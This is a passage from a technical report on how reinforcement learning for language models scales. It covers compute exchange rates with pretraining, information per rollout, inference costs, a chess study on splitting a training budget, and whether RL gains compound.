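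Sun and colleagues tested transfer within one kind of task: writing programs that simulate bouncing balls. After RL on basic problems, their model solved 50% to 75% of slightly harder ones but fewer than 10% of the hardest. It solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two skills it had practised separately, up from almost none. It still solved almost none of the problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as finding starting conditions that make the motion repeat exactly.

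These results give some support to Patel's doubts about transfer. RL on one subject can help with others, but a developer can't assume it will and would have to measure the effect for each model.

### The value of a rare solution

A solution that appears once in a thousand attempts has little practical value unless something can pick it out. A checker can do this for a formal proof or a well-tested program, though the developer pays for about a thousand attempts per success. But nobody will read a thousand answers to a medical question or a thousand business plans to find the good one. On such tasks, a model that RL has taken from a 0.1% to a 60% success rate is much more useful, even if its pass@1,024 has not changed.

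High coverage matters more to a developer who plans further training, because a model that has stopped producing rare solutions leaves the next round of RL fewer solutions to reinforce. A drop in pass@1,024 could therefore be an early sign of a lower limit on what further RL can achieve, even while pass@1 is rising.

None of the four main studies tested RL at the scale of a frontier model. Yue, Wen, Sun, Cheng and their colleagues all used models with at most 32 billion parameters. Yue and colleagues trained for 450 steps in their controlled run, and Cheng and colleagues tested coverage after 200 steps, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 10,400. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more RL would eventually take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

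Repeating the test on a frontier model would require access to the pre-RL version, as well as harder problems. A stronger base model solves most of an existing benchmark within a few attempts, which leaves RL little coverage to add. The clearest gains so far came on tasks where the base model almost always failed.

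## Converting RL compute into its equivalent in pretraining

Developers choosing between a larger model and more RL would want to know how much RL compute it takes to match a given increase in pretraining compute. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Toby Ord estimated that RL compute would have to grow about a million-fold to match the gain from one step between GPT generations, which took about 100 times the pretraining compute. An Oxford preprint from November 2025, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, repeats the argument with slightly more evidence.

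### From OpenAI's charts to a factor of a million

Ord had no data comparing RL with pretraining directly, so he converted each into inference compute.

For RL, he used OpenAI's two o1 charts. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase. RL compute therefore has to grow by about twice as many powers of ten for the same gain. Matching the gain from 10 times the inference compute takes about 100 times the RL compute, and matching the gain from 100 times takes about 10,000 times.

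For pretraining, Ord relied on Jones's study of the board game Hex and a 2023 analysis by Epoch AI. He reads both as estimating that 1,000 times the inference compute achieves as much as 100 times the training compute. The whole conversion is then

10² (pretraining) → 10³ (inference) → 10⁶ (RL)

Each power of ten in pretraining compute is equivalent to 1.5 powers of ten in inference compute, and each power of ten in inference compute is equivalent to 2 in RL compute. A GPT-sized step, which is two powers of ten in pretraining, therefore takes 2 × 1.5 × 2 = 6 powers of ten in RL. In general, the RL factor is the cube of the pretraining factor, so ten times the RL compute is equivalent to only 10^(1/3), or about 2.2, times the pretraining compute. Ord calls the comparison with pretraining "an educated guess".

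### Why RL was still a good deal

Scaling RL has added little to total training compute so far because developers started with so little RL. In Ord's example of o1 and o3, if RL took total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute, a tenfold increase in RL raised the total by only about 9%. The table repeats this calculation for other starting levels and compares the added compute with that required for the equivalent increase in pretraining.

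| RL compute at the start, relative to pretraining | Increase in total compute from 10 times the RL | Increase in total compute from 2.2 times the pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times | 2.14 times |
| 10% | 1.82 times | 2.05 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times | 1.58 times |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times | 1.10 times |

Even at Ord's exchange rate, the tenfold increase in RL is the cheaper choice until RL reaches about 13% of pretraining compute.

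Ord estimated that RL compute had grown about a millionfold by late 2025 while at most doubling the total cost of training. By his conversion, this gave developers the equivalent of a GPT generation, which would otherwise have multiplied the cost by a hundred. They could not repeat this once RL had reached the scale of pretraining, as xAI said it had with Grok 4. Another millionfold increase from there would require replacing each of xAI's 200,000 GPUs with five data centres the size of the original, and using five years of the world's electricity production.

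Ord gave a more detailed forecast in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* (2026). He saw room for RL compute to grow roughly tenfold before it matched pretraining, and another tenfold after that, because GPT-4.5 had shown that developers could afford a run of that size. By his conversion, the two increases together are equivalent to about 4.6 times the pretraining compute. He expected appreciable slowing from 2027 onwards, so it is too early to judge the forecast from 2026 models. Those models are also a poor test of the conversion, because developers have returned to larger pretraining runs while increasing RL and inference.

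### How well each step holds up

Epoch AI cautions against drawing strong conclusions from the o1 chart, partly because its axes are unlabelled. A later version, which Ord reproduces in his preprint, gives the relative compute and confirms that both axes cover a factor of 100. This partly answers the objection, but both slopes still come from a few points on one benchmark.

Small errors in the slopes matter because the conversion multiplies exponents. Dividing 30 by 16.5 gives 1.8, which Ord rounds to 2.

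| Assumption | RL compute needed to match 100 times the pretraining |
|---|---|
| Ord's rounded figures | 1,000,000 times |
| The slope ratio without rounding | about 280,000 times |
| Inference compute as effective as pretraining | 10,000 times |
| RL slope twice as steep | 1,000 times |

Epoch AI gives a reason to take the last row seriously. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the ScaleRL method had more than twice the slope of GRPO on comparable benchmarks. This shows that the slope depends on the training method, but not that OpenAI's slope has doubled, because the runs were far smaller than o1's or o3's. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient when it was a small part of the training cost, and Epoch AI thinks that better and more varied RL tasks have probably improved the slope since.

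Ord has further evidence for the RL slope, all of it from OpenAI. The slope he reads from the o3 chart, 15.5 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, closely matches the o1 chart. On a chart of score against tokens used, o3 also matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, as expected if ten times the RL were worth three times the inference. However, o3 may have differed from o1 in other ways. GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens on two benchmarks, which Ord points out would fit another tenfold increase in RL. This is not an independent check, because OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-5's RL compute.

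Other results also support the inference slope. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and several OpenAI models also gained about 60 points from a hundredfold increase in inference compute, on another AIME test and on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1. But Ord notes that some combinations of model and benchmark level off earlier or have a different slope. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, he also warns that a logarithmic compute axis makes it hard to distinguish o1's scaling from brute force.

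The evidence for converting inference compute into pretraining compute is weaker. Jones's agents learned Hex by self-play, so their training compute was RL compute. If Ord reads the study correctly, a hundredfold increase in RL training was equivalent to a thousandfold increase in inference in Hex. In the o1 charts, it was equivalent to only a tenfold increase. The Hex result is therefore evidence that the exchange rate between training and inference varies greatly across settings, but it provides little evidence about next-token prediction.

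AIME scores provide a rough check on the conversion. If 1,000 times the inference compute adds about 90 points, 100 times the pretraining compute should add about as many. Yet all of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's pretraining had brought it to only 15.6% before RL, and RL with 3.75% as much compute then added 62 points. The comparison overstates the value of RL compute, because RL could work only after pretraining had made the model capable enough. A single exchange rate can't describe both AIME and tests of general knowledge, where the result might well favour pretraining.

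Some tasks have no exchange rate. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that more inference is often cheaper when it already lets a model solve a task. But it points out that RL also lets models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of inference. Its examples come from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete by how long the tasks take humans. Readers of Ord's post made the same objection, and one asked whether Grok 4 without its RL could match the finished model if given 100 times the inference compute.

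### Gains that appear only with longer reasoning

Ord replied that RL does raise what a model can achieve, but most of the benefit comes from longer reasoning. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* supports this by comparing two Anthropic models. Ord plotted Claude Sonnet 3.7's scores against the number of tokens it used and drew a trend line. He measured how far the assumed base model, the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, fell below that line at its own answer length. He counted this gap as the gain from RL and the rest of the improvement as the gain from longer reasoning.

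| Benchmark | Gain from RL at the same length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest answers were about 30 times as long as the base model's. An earlier analysis by Ho and Berg at Epoch AI used Claude Sonnet 3.7's score with thinking mode off and credited RL with about half of the gains. Even with thinking mode off, the model's reasoning was about twice as long as the base model's, and Ord's method accounts for this difference.

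The split between RL and longer reasoning depends on which one is counted first. Suppose the base model would have gained nothing on the MATH problems from reasoning 30 times longer, because it had not learned to use the extra tokens. Counting RL first, as in the table, credits 6 points to RL and 28 to longer reasoning. Counting longer reasoning first credits all 34 points to RL. Ord counts RL first, which is right for working out running costs, since a user gets the 28 points only by paying for longer answers. That order doesn't show that a developer could have had those points without RL.

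If o1's answers grew longer during RL, the o1 chart has the same problem, and the RL slope at a fixed answer length would be even shallower than the one Ord used.

### Bits of information per token

Ord thought that poor returns on RL fitted an argument he had made a few weeks earlier in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He had argued that a model can learn only as much from training as the training signal contains, and that RL's signal contains very little information. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the information gained from the result of a fair coin toss.

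In pretraining, the model finds out which of perhaps 100,000 possible tokens came next. This is worth at most about 16 bits, and about 3 bits once the model predicts text fairly well. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, a rollout with success probability p provides on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit at most, when the model succeeds half the time, and the model receives it only once per rollout. The table assumes rollouts of 10,000 tokens.

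| Success rate | Bits per rollout | Bits per token | Pretraining's 3 bits per token, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.0001 | 30,000 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.000047 | about 64,000 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.000008 | about 370,000 |

For long software tasks, Ord suggests a million tokens per rollout as a reasonable guess, which makes the multiples a hundred times larger.

Dwarkesh Patel focuses on the bits per rollout. He imagines using RL to teach an untrained model to predict a single token. The model guesses right about once in 100,000 attempts, so each reward carries about 0.0002 bits, while pretraining supplies the right token. RL therefore becomes efficient only after pretraining has raised the success rate well above 1%. Readers corrected Patel's initial suggestion that RL provides more information than supervised training when success rates are high, pointing out that anyone who learns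 the right answer also learns whether their guess was right. If three options have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, learning the right answer provides 1.49 bits on average, while learning only whether a guess was right provides 0.91.

Ord and Patel both accept that some bits of information are more valuable than others. Ord considers the exact wording of a hastily written online comment nearly worthless, whereas knowing whether an attempt succeeded is almost always useful. Patel adds that a textbook may explain how to do a task without showing how a particular model should notice and correct its own mistakes. RL can teach this because it trains on the model's own attempts.

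*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post, argues that RL works mainly because its reward concerns only success at the task. Most of what a model learns in pretraining is irrelevant to any given task, which dilutes the useful signal. As evidence, the post compares RL with fine-tuning a model on its own successful rollouts. Fine-tuning computes a loss on every token, so it would do much better than RL if information per token were what mattered, but in practice it does worse.

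That comparison weakens Ord's argument less than it seems to. A model's own rollouts give it almost no new information except that they passed the check. Fine-tuning on them therefore also provides at most about one new bit per rollout, however many tokens it trains on. It usually ignores failed attempts, while GRPO lowers their probability.

The post agrees with Patel about the limits of RL. A few well-aimed bits of information can greatly improve a skill the base model nearly has, but they can't teach a language from scratch. Developers therefore prepare models for RL with "mid-training", which uses next-token prediction on data similar to the RL tasks.

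### Rollouts that grow during training

Gaining little information per unit of compute doesn't by itself explain RL's shallow slope, as a commenter on Ord's October post pointed out. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining to learn the same amount, its curve would lie four powers of ten to the right, but each tenfold increase in compute would still add as much as it does in pretraining. The slope becomes shallower only if the information gained per unit of compute keeps falling during training.

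Rollouts that get longer during training could cause such a fall. Ord replied that, in DeepSeek's R1 run, average length rose roughly linearly from about 500 to 9,000 tokens over 8,000 steps. If each step's compute is proportional to its step number, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps. If the score rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against the logarithm of compute is half what it would be if rollout length stayed constant.

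The effect in the R1 run was slightly smaller, because rollouts didn't start at zero length. By Ord's figures, going from 800 to 8,000 steps multiplied the number of tokens by about 51, not 100. RL would then need about 1.7 times as many powers of ten as at a fixed length, instead of twice as many.

This could account for much of the poor scaling, but not for the full factor of three in Ord's conversion. The commenter guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many powers of ten as pretraining, which puts a GPT-sized step at 1,000 to 10,000 times the RL compute. He also expected the gap to narrow. While RL was cheap, developers could raise compute more easily than collect new tasks, and models overfitted to the existing ones. As compute becomes the larger expense, it makes sense to spend more on tasks and to control rollout length.

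### Operations, GPU-hours and idle hardware

Whether RL has caught up with pretraining depends on how one counts compute. By the usual estimate, a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to generate a token and 6N to train on it. An RL token therefore requires about 8N operations, compared with 6N in pretraining. Discarding rollouts raises this figure. In the BroRL run with 16 rollouts per prompt, dynamic sampling kept 41% of rollouts, so the run generated about 2.4 tokens for each one used in training, for a total of about 11N operations.

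Generation takes up a much larger share of GPU-hours than of operations. Khatri and colleagues used 64 of their 80 GPUs for generation, though it accounts for only about a quarter of the operations if the model trains once on every token. A generation operation then takes about 12 times as much GPU time as a training operation. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* attributes the slowness of generation to memory. A model has to write its answer one token at a time, and the GPU spends much of that time fetching data instead of calculating. Some GPUs may also sit idle until the longest rollout in a batch finishes.

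If RL uses 10% of a chip's capacity and pretraining uses 30%, both within Epoch AI's assumed ranges, then RL performs only a third as many operations in the same number of GPU-hours. DeepSeek-R1's 5% share of GPU-hours would fall to less than 2% of operations. Ord's information argument is based on operations, so RL would look worse in a comparison based on GPU-hours.

### Whether longer answers stay expensive

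A developer trains a model once, but longer answers require more compute every time someone uses it. In Ord's account of the first reasoning models, RL increased training compute by about 1%, while the best results needed about 30 times as much inference compute. If a developer had previously used equal compute for training and inference, these changes would multiply the total by about 15. As the number of users grows, training compute per user falls, but total inference compute rises.

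In its February 2026 reply, Epoch AI accepts that these costs can be high at first but doubts that they stay high. It estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Its main example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell by a factor of about 3 in eight months, or about 5 at an annual rate.

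Epoch AI gives several reasons for the fall:

- Developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones.
- Better software and newer chips make each token cheaper.
- Models can learn to reason more concisely, as Claude did between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

At the fastest rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI warns that the trend may slow, since very small models may never become good general agents. Benchmark results may also overstate the trend, because models trained by imitation tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses.

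In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) also found that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen remarkably fast, but that much of the progress on benchmarks has required more expensive models. Ord and Epoch AI can therefore both be right, because the price of last year's capability can fall while the price of the newest capability rises. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI expects something similar if current trends continue. Access to frontier models would become more expensive, especially for agents that work with long inputs, while everyday users would move to smaller models that soon catch up.

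A rising price matters less if the newest models also do larger jobs, so Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* compares the cost of AI with the cost of paying a person for the same work. Suppose a person charges $100 an hour and a model does a one-hour task for $5. If a newer model does an eight-hour task for $40, it costs eight times as much but still only 5% of the human price. If the $40 instead goes toward doing the one-hour task more reliably, the cost rises to 40% of the human price, and developers can't repeat such an increase many times.

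Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 consisted of models doing larger tasks at a similar fraction of human cost. Its charts illustrate the idea with invented data, so they are not evidence for it. Ord notes in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that METR's results show task length rising exponentially but leave out what the work costs. A reader of the Redwood post suggested comparing how quickly task length and inference cost double. If cost doubles faster, agents are becoming more expensive relative to the people who could do the same work.

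## Dividing a budget between a larger model and more RL

Ord's exchange rate combines measurements from different systems. Researchers can compare the two routes more directly in one experiment by training models of several sizes on several amounts of text, giving each one RL, and seeing which combination scores best for the compute it used. Two studies come closest to this. One covers language models with up to 72 billion parameters but counts only RL compute, while the other counts all the training compute but uses models that play chess.

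### How model size affects the speed of RL

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applied GRPO to seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 50,000 maths problems, repeated each configuration three times, and tested the results on 500 held-out problems. For each model, they fitted a power law to the error rate L, the share of test problems it got wrong:

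log L = −k(N)·log C + E(N)

C is RL compute, E(N) sets the height of the line, and k(N) sets how fast the error falls. That speed depends on N, the number of parameters:

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

Learning speed rises with model size toward a maximum, K_max, and a model with N₀ parameters learns at half that speed. One fit to the base models gave a K_max of 0.135 and an N₀ of 13.1 billion. The table shows how much of the remaining error a tenfold increase in RL compute removes, calculated from these constants.

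| Parameters | k(N) | Error removed by ten times the RL compute | Measured pass@1 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.005 | 1% | 7.0% |
| 3 billion | 0.025 | 6% | 18.2% |
| 7 billion | 0.047 | 10% | 33.8% |
| 14 billion | 0.070 | 15% | 45.0% |
| 32 billion | 0.096 | 20% | 54.0% |
| 72 billion | 0.114 | 23% | 60.7% |
| No limit | 0.135 | 27% | |

Larger models learned faster, as in ScaleRL, where a larger model surpassed an 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth of the RL compute. But the benefit shrinks with size. Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters raises k by almost half, while going from 32 to 72 billion raises it by about a fifth.

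At equal RL compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one early in training. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) describes the trade-off behind this result, which is that a larger model uses more operations per token, so the same budget allows fewer rollouts and updates. In this comparison, the 72-billion-parameter model could process fewer than half as many tokens as the smaller model.

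The evidence that learning speed levels off is limited, because only one model was larger than 32 billion parameters and the formula for k(N) has a built-in maximum. Different fits to the Qwen results put N₀ anywhere from 13 to 28 billion. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues try an S-shaped curve instead and estimate the most that RL could reduce each model's error rate. They estimate 19 points at 7 billion parameters, 25 at 14 billion, 33 at 32 billion and 31 at 72 billion. These estimates also suggest levelling off, although larger models start with fewer errors to remove.

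The study also tested how often a developer can reuse training problems. The team fixed the total number of problems a model saw and drew them from smaller and smaller sets. Repeating each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but repeating it 100 times led to overfitting. If the total were 50,000, for example, 25 repeats would require only 2,000 different problems. A developer with few problems can therefore still spend more on RL, at least at first.

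These results don't show how to divide a whole training budget, because the compute figures leave out pretraining and the generation of rollouts. On the same text, a 72-billion-parameter model takes 2.25 times as much compute to pretrain as a 32-billion one. Parameter count also doesn't fully determine how a model responds to RL, so something else about its earlier training must matter too. When the team repeated the experiment on Llama 3 models, the same formula fitted, but the fitted constants imply that ten times the RL compute removes about 16% of the error of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, compared with 21% for the instruction-tuned Qwen model with 72 billion.

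### Varying pretraining and RL together in chess

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues chose chess because it let them control the training before RL. Their models need a vocabulary of only 81 tokens, small models can play reasonably well, and a program can check every move.

The team first pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the next token in records of human chess games. The runs used between 200 million and 52 billion tokens. Next came supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trained the models on worked examples that each listed several ways a chess puzzle might continue, then gave an answer. Finally, they trained the models with GRPO on about 62,000 puzzles and rewarded a rollout only if every move in the solution was correct.

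The RL stage used models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters, each taken from several points in pretraining. This gave 36 combinations of model size, pretraining and RL. The study estimated pretraining compute as 6ND. For RL, it counted 10 operations per parameter for each rollout token instead of the usual 8, because each token also went through a reference copy of the model.

Shen and colleagues fitted their log-linear law to each run's pass@1, then looked for a way to predict the height and slope of each fitted line from the pretraining. The result is

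R = f(L) + g(N, T)·(log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

- R is the predicted pass@1 and C_RL is the RL compute.
- L is the pretraining loss on human games that the model has not seen. f(L) is the predicted score after a reference amount of RL, C_ref, which the team set at 10²⁰ operations.
- N is the number of parameters and T the number of pretraining tokens. g(N, T) is the slope, or the gain in score from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

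With 10¹⁹ operations of RL, the part in brackets is −1, so the predicted score is f(L) minus one slope.

The team fitted f as 0.031 + 129.85·e^(−12.85L). Under this fit, the predicted puzzle-solving score rises from 24% to 43% as pretraining loss falls from 0.50 to 0.45. The rank correlation between pretraining loss and the score after RL had an absolute value between 0.93 and 0.99, where 1 would mean that ordering the models by loss also orders them exactly by score. The correlation was strongest at the highest levels of RL compute.

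Some of those high-compute scores are extrapolations. The longest run in the study was 5,000 steps. Over that many steps, a 50-million-parameter model would use only about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations to generate and train on its answers, even if every answer reached the maximum length. Its score at 10²⁰ operations therefore comes from extending the fitted line.

The slope rose with the logarithm of pretraining tokens (correlation 0.84) and less with parameters. When the team refitted the law four times, leaving out one model size each time, ten times the tokens raised the slope by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, while ten times the parameters raised it by 0.4 to 1.4. Parameters still matter, because a larger model also has a lower loss, which raises f.

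To test the law, the team predicted each of the 36 runs from a fit to the other 35. The typical error was 1.0 point when they used the measured pretraining loss and 1.9 points when they had to predict the loss as well. It rose to 4.8 points when they predicted the largest models from the three smaller sizes. The law is better at predicting how high a run will score than how its score will change. With predicted losses, a flat line at the run's own average fits most runs better than the law does. Shen and colleagues note that some runs were nearly flat, which makes this comparison harsh.

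### Choosing a split at a fixed budget

A developer who has fitted such a law can use it to choose a split without training every candidate:

1. Pick a model size and subtract the cost of supervised fine-tuning from the budget. For each possible number of pretraining tokens, pretraining takes 6NT operations and RL gets the rest.
2. Estimate the pretraining loss for each split, using a pretraining law fitted to smaller runs.
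3. Calculate f and g, and use them to predict the score.
4. Repeat this for other model sizes and keep the combination with the highest predicted score.
5. Check that the prediction is possible. It can't exceed 100% or the ceiling that RL can reach from that pretrained model.

Suppose the budget is 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, the model has 200 million parameters, and fine-tuning uses almost no compute. The table uses the chess study's formula for f and its estimate of how fast loss falls with more tokens. The starting values for loss and slope are invented.

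| RL share of budget | Pretraining tokens | Predicted loss | f(L) | Slope (points) | Predicted pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15.8 billion | 0.481 | 30.1% | 4.96 | 20.2% |
| 20% | 13.3 billion | 0.483 | 29.2% | 4.84 | 22.5% |
| 30% | 11.7 billion | 0.485 | 28.5% | 4.74 | 22.7% |
| 40% | 10.0 billion | 0.488 | 27.6% | 4.62 | 22.5% |
| 60% | 6.7 billion | 0.497 | 24.9% | 4.32 | 21.0% |
| 80% | 3.3 billion | 0.520 | 19.5% | 3.81 | 16.5% |

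At a 30% share, RL gets 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is 1.22 powers of ten below the reference. The predicted score is therefore 28.5 − 1.22 × 4.74, or 22.7%. Moving from a 5% to a 30% share lowers f by 1.6 points, but it also gives RL six times the compute, which raises the predicted score by more than that. Above 30%, f falls too quickly for the extra RL compute to make up the difference.

Any share from 20% to 40% gives nearly the same score, so a developer with this budget wouldn't need to find the exact optimum. The real chess law is also flat near its peak.

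Checking that a predicted score is below 100% is too weak a test, because the real ceiling can be much lower. At a slope of 4.74 points, the best split would need another 16 tenfold increases in RL compute before the law predicted a score above 100%. But the sigmoids that Shen and colleagues fitted to the 20-million-parameter runs had ceilings between 12% and 47%, on a somewhat easier set of puzzles. Models with a lower pretraining loss had higher ceilings. A prediction of 60% for one of these models would pass the test but be well above any score RL was likely to reach.

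### How the best split changed with the budget

Shen and colleagues applied this procedure to 13 model sizes and 260 budgets, trying about 400 splits for each combination. As the budget grew, the best model became larger and the best RL share rose from about 20% of compute at 50 million parameters to about 28% at 680 million. The amount of pretraining text stayed close to what the chess pretraining law gives for the pretraining part of the budget.

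At a 28% share, RL gets about 39% as much compute as pretraining, roughly ten times the ratio for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. These are shares of operations, so RL's share of GPU-hours would be larger.

The formula implies that the best RL share rises with budget. For a given pretrained model, each tenfold increase in RL compute adds a fixed number of points, while pretraining has diminishing returns because the loss can't fall below about 0.41, where f is about 68%. The measured runs are better evidence, since they don't depend on the formula. Among the 20-million-parameter runs, the best RL share rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. Part of that rise may come from holding the model size fixed, since a model this small soon stops benefiting from more text. A developer with a larger budget could pretrain a bigger model instead.

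Putting more of the budget into pretraining often gave a higher pass@16. For the 20-million-parameter model, pass@16 rose sharply at the start of RL and then slowly. For larger models, it stayed nearly flat during RL and sometimes fell slightly, while extra pretraining could still raise it. The best split therefore depends on how people will use the model. A developer who can check 16 answers and keep the right one should spend more on pretraining than one who needs the first answer to be correct.

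### What RL changed on easy and hard puzzles

The team could also use chess to see where those gains came from. For each position, they sampled 128 reasoning traces and calculated the probability the model gave to every legal move, before and after RL.

On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three choices. Two other changes were more common on hard puzzles. In some cases, a correct move with a probability below 5% rose into the top three, which the team calls "tail discovery". In others, the correct move stayed outside the top three and RL strengthened the wrong move that the model already preferred. Gains on some puzzles and losses on others help explain why pass@16 changed so little.

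In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move. Supervised fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves. Over 750 steps of RL, the correct move became the most likely, though another wrong move kept a substantial share.

RL did more than evenly sharpen the model's existing probabilities. If it had done only that, raising all the old probabilities to the same power and rescaling them should roughly reproduce the new ones. The best single power accounted for only 17% of the difference between the two sets.

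This is weaker evidence of new ability than the term "tail discovery" suggests. A move with a probability of 4% has a 48% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts, so the model could already have found many of these moves. RL also widened the model's search more than it deepened it. The traces considered more alternatives, but when a solution needed four of the model's own moves, few traces contained all four.

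### How far the chess results apply

The team looked for the same pattern in language using 14 versions of a model with about 1 billion parameters, pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. Each version received the same fine-tuning and RL on maths problems. Versions with a lower pretraining loss again scored higher after RL, and those with more pretraining improved faster. Because all the versions were the same size, the test can't isolate the effect of parameter count, and the team did not use it to estimate the best split.

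The percentages are even less certain outside chess, because each chess puzzle has a single correct solution and the models need no general knowledge. The RL experiments in chess also stopped at 680 million parameters. The team had meant to adjust how the models track positions in longer texts during fine-tuning, but the change was mistakenly not applied. Correcting this improved scores after fine-tuning, especially for the smaller models, so the mistake may have distorted the comparison between sizes.

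Zheng and colleagues trained game-playing agents entirely through RL, with no pretraining, so they divided compute between a larger network and more play. In both of their games, the best use of ten times the compute was a network about 2.7 times larger and about 3.7 times as much play. A developer can't use this result to decide how much to pretrain, but it shows that more RL compute can also justify a larger model.

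### Starting RL before pretraining ends

A fixed budget also raises the question of how early RL can begin. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied RL to versions saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens, RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K, a school maths test, from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens onwards, RL alone did about as well as supervised fine-tuning followed by RL. Between those points, some runs did not improve, and the reported scores come from the runs that did.

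RL was less effective on harder, competition-style problems, so the team tried two changes to pretraining. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on the same text raised scores both before and after RL but did not increase the gain from RL. Training the original model on 10 billion extra tokens, mostly of maths and reasoning, made that gain much larger. By the 6ND estimate, the bigger model used four times as much pretraining compute as the original, while the extra tokens added only 20%. This fits the chess result that the RL slope depends more on tokens than on parameters, though the choice of text probably mattered here as well as the amount.

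Bansal and colleagues trained every RL run until it stopped improving, without holding the total budget fixed, so their study doesn't show that starting RL early saves compute. In the chess study, where the budget was fixed, starting from a weakly pretrained model did not help.

The order of the stages may also affect pass@k. When Bansal and colleagues applied RL directly to a pretrained model, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. After supervised fine-tuning, RL raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. The chess models all went through fine-tuning first, which may partly explain why their pass@16 hardly improved. The rise in pass@32 doesn't refute Yue and colleagues, whose base models sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to catch up with the RL-trained models.

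### A theoretical case in which RL's share doesn't keep rising

Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, studied pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RL in a model simple enough to analyse with equations. In this model, pretraining finds which features of the data matter, and later training can use only those features. In supervised fine-tuning, the learner gets a label for each yes-or-no decision in a series, though some labels are wrong. In RL, it gets a reward only if every decision in the series is right. With six decisions and a 50% chance of getting each one right, only 1 attempt in 64 gets a reward, so some supervised fine-tuning before RL can help.

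In this model, neither later stage can recover useful features that the learner missed during pretraining. When the amount of pretraining data is large, quadrupling it roughly halves the error that remains even with the best possible later training.

Patel and colleagues calculated the best way to divide compute among the stages and found that noisier labels favoured RL over supervised fine-tuning. But RL's best share could rise over one range of budgets and fall over another. Their learner is far simpler than a language model, so this doesn't contradict the steady rise in chess, but a developer can't assume that rise will continue at larger budgets. Cheng and colleagues found that even the best settings within RL depend on the combination of base model and problem set, so a developer would have to refit the law for each new combination.

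## Testing whether RL gains compound

Gains compound when one round of training raises the gain per unit of compute in the next. People use the word "compound" for at least four different claims:

- RL works better on a better pretrained model.
- Skills that a model learns in one domain help it in others.
- An RL-trained model produces data, tasks or graders for the next round.
- Better models speed up the research that produces their successors.

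Each claim can be true without the gains compounding. The gains compound only if the result of one round also makes the next round more productive, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the remaining problems.

### Better pretrained models

The chess experiments support the claim about pretraining, since models pretrained on more text gained more from extra RL.

The main objection is that this effect runs in one direction, because the better starting model comes from more pretraining and the previous round of RL contributes nothing to it. RL gains would compound if RL-trained models wrote better pretraining text or helped researchers find better methods, but the chess study tested neither possibility.

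### Skills that carry over

Developers are betting that RL on enough tasks will teach a model skills general enough to learn a new job while doing it. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel agrees that learning within a single session has been improving as developers do more RL.

He objects that the model loses what it learned when the session ends, unless the developer trains it back into the parameters. He puts inference at 30% to 50% of a developer's compute and says it currently does little to improve the model. Cheng and colleagues found that transfer was also uneven when they tested maths-trained models on other subjects.

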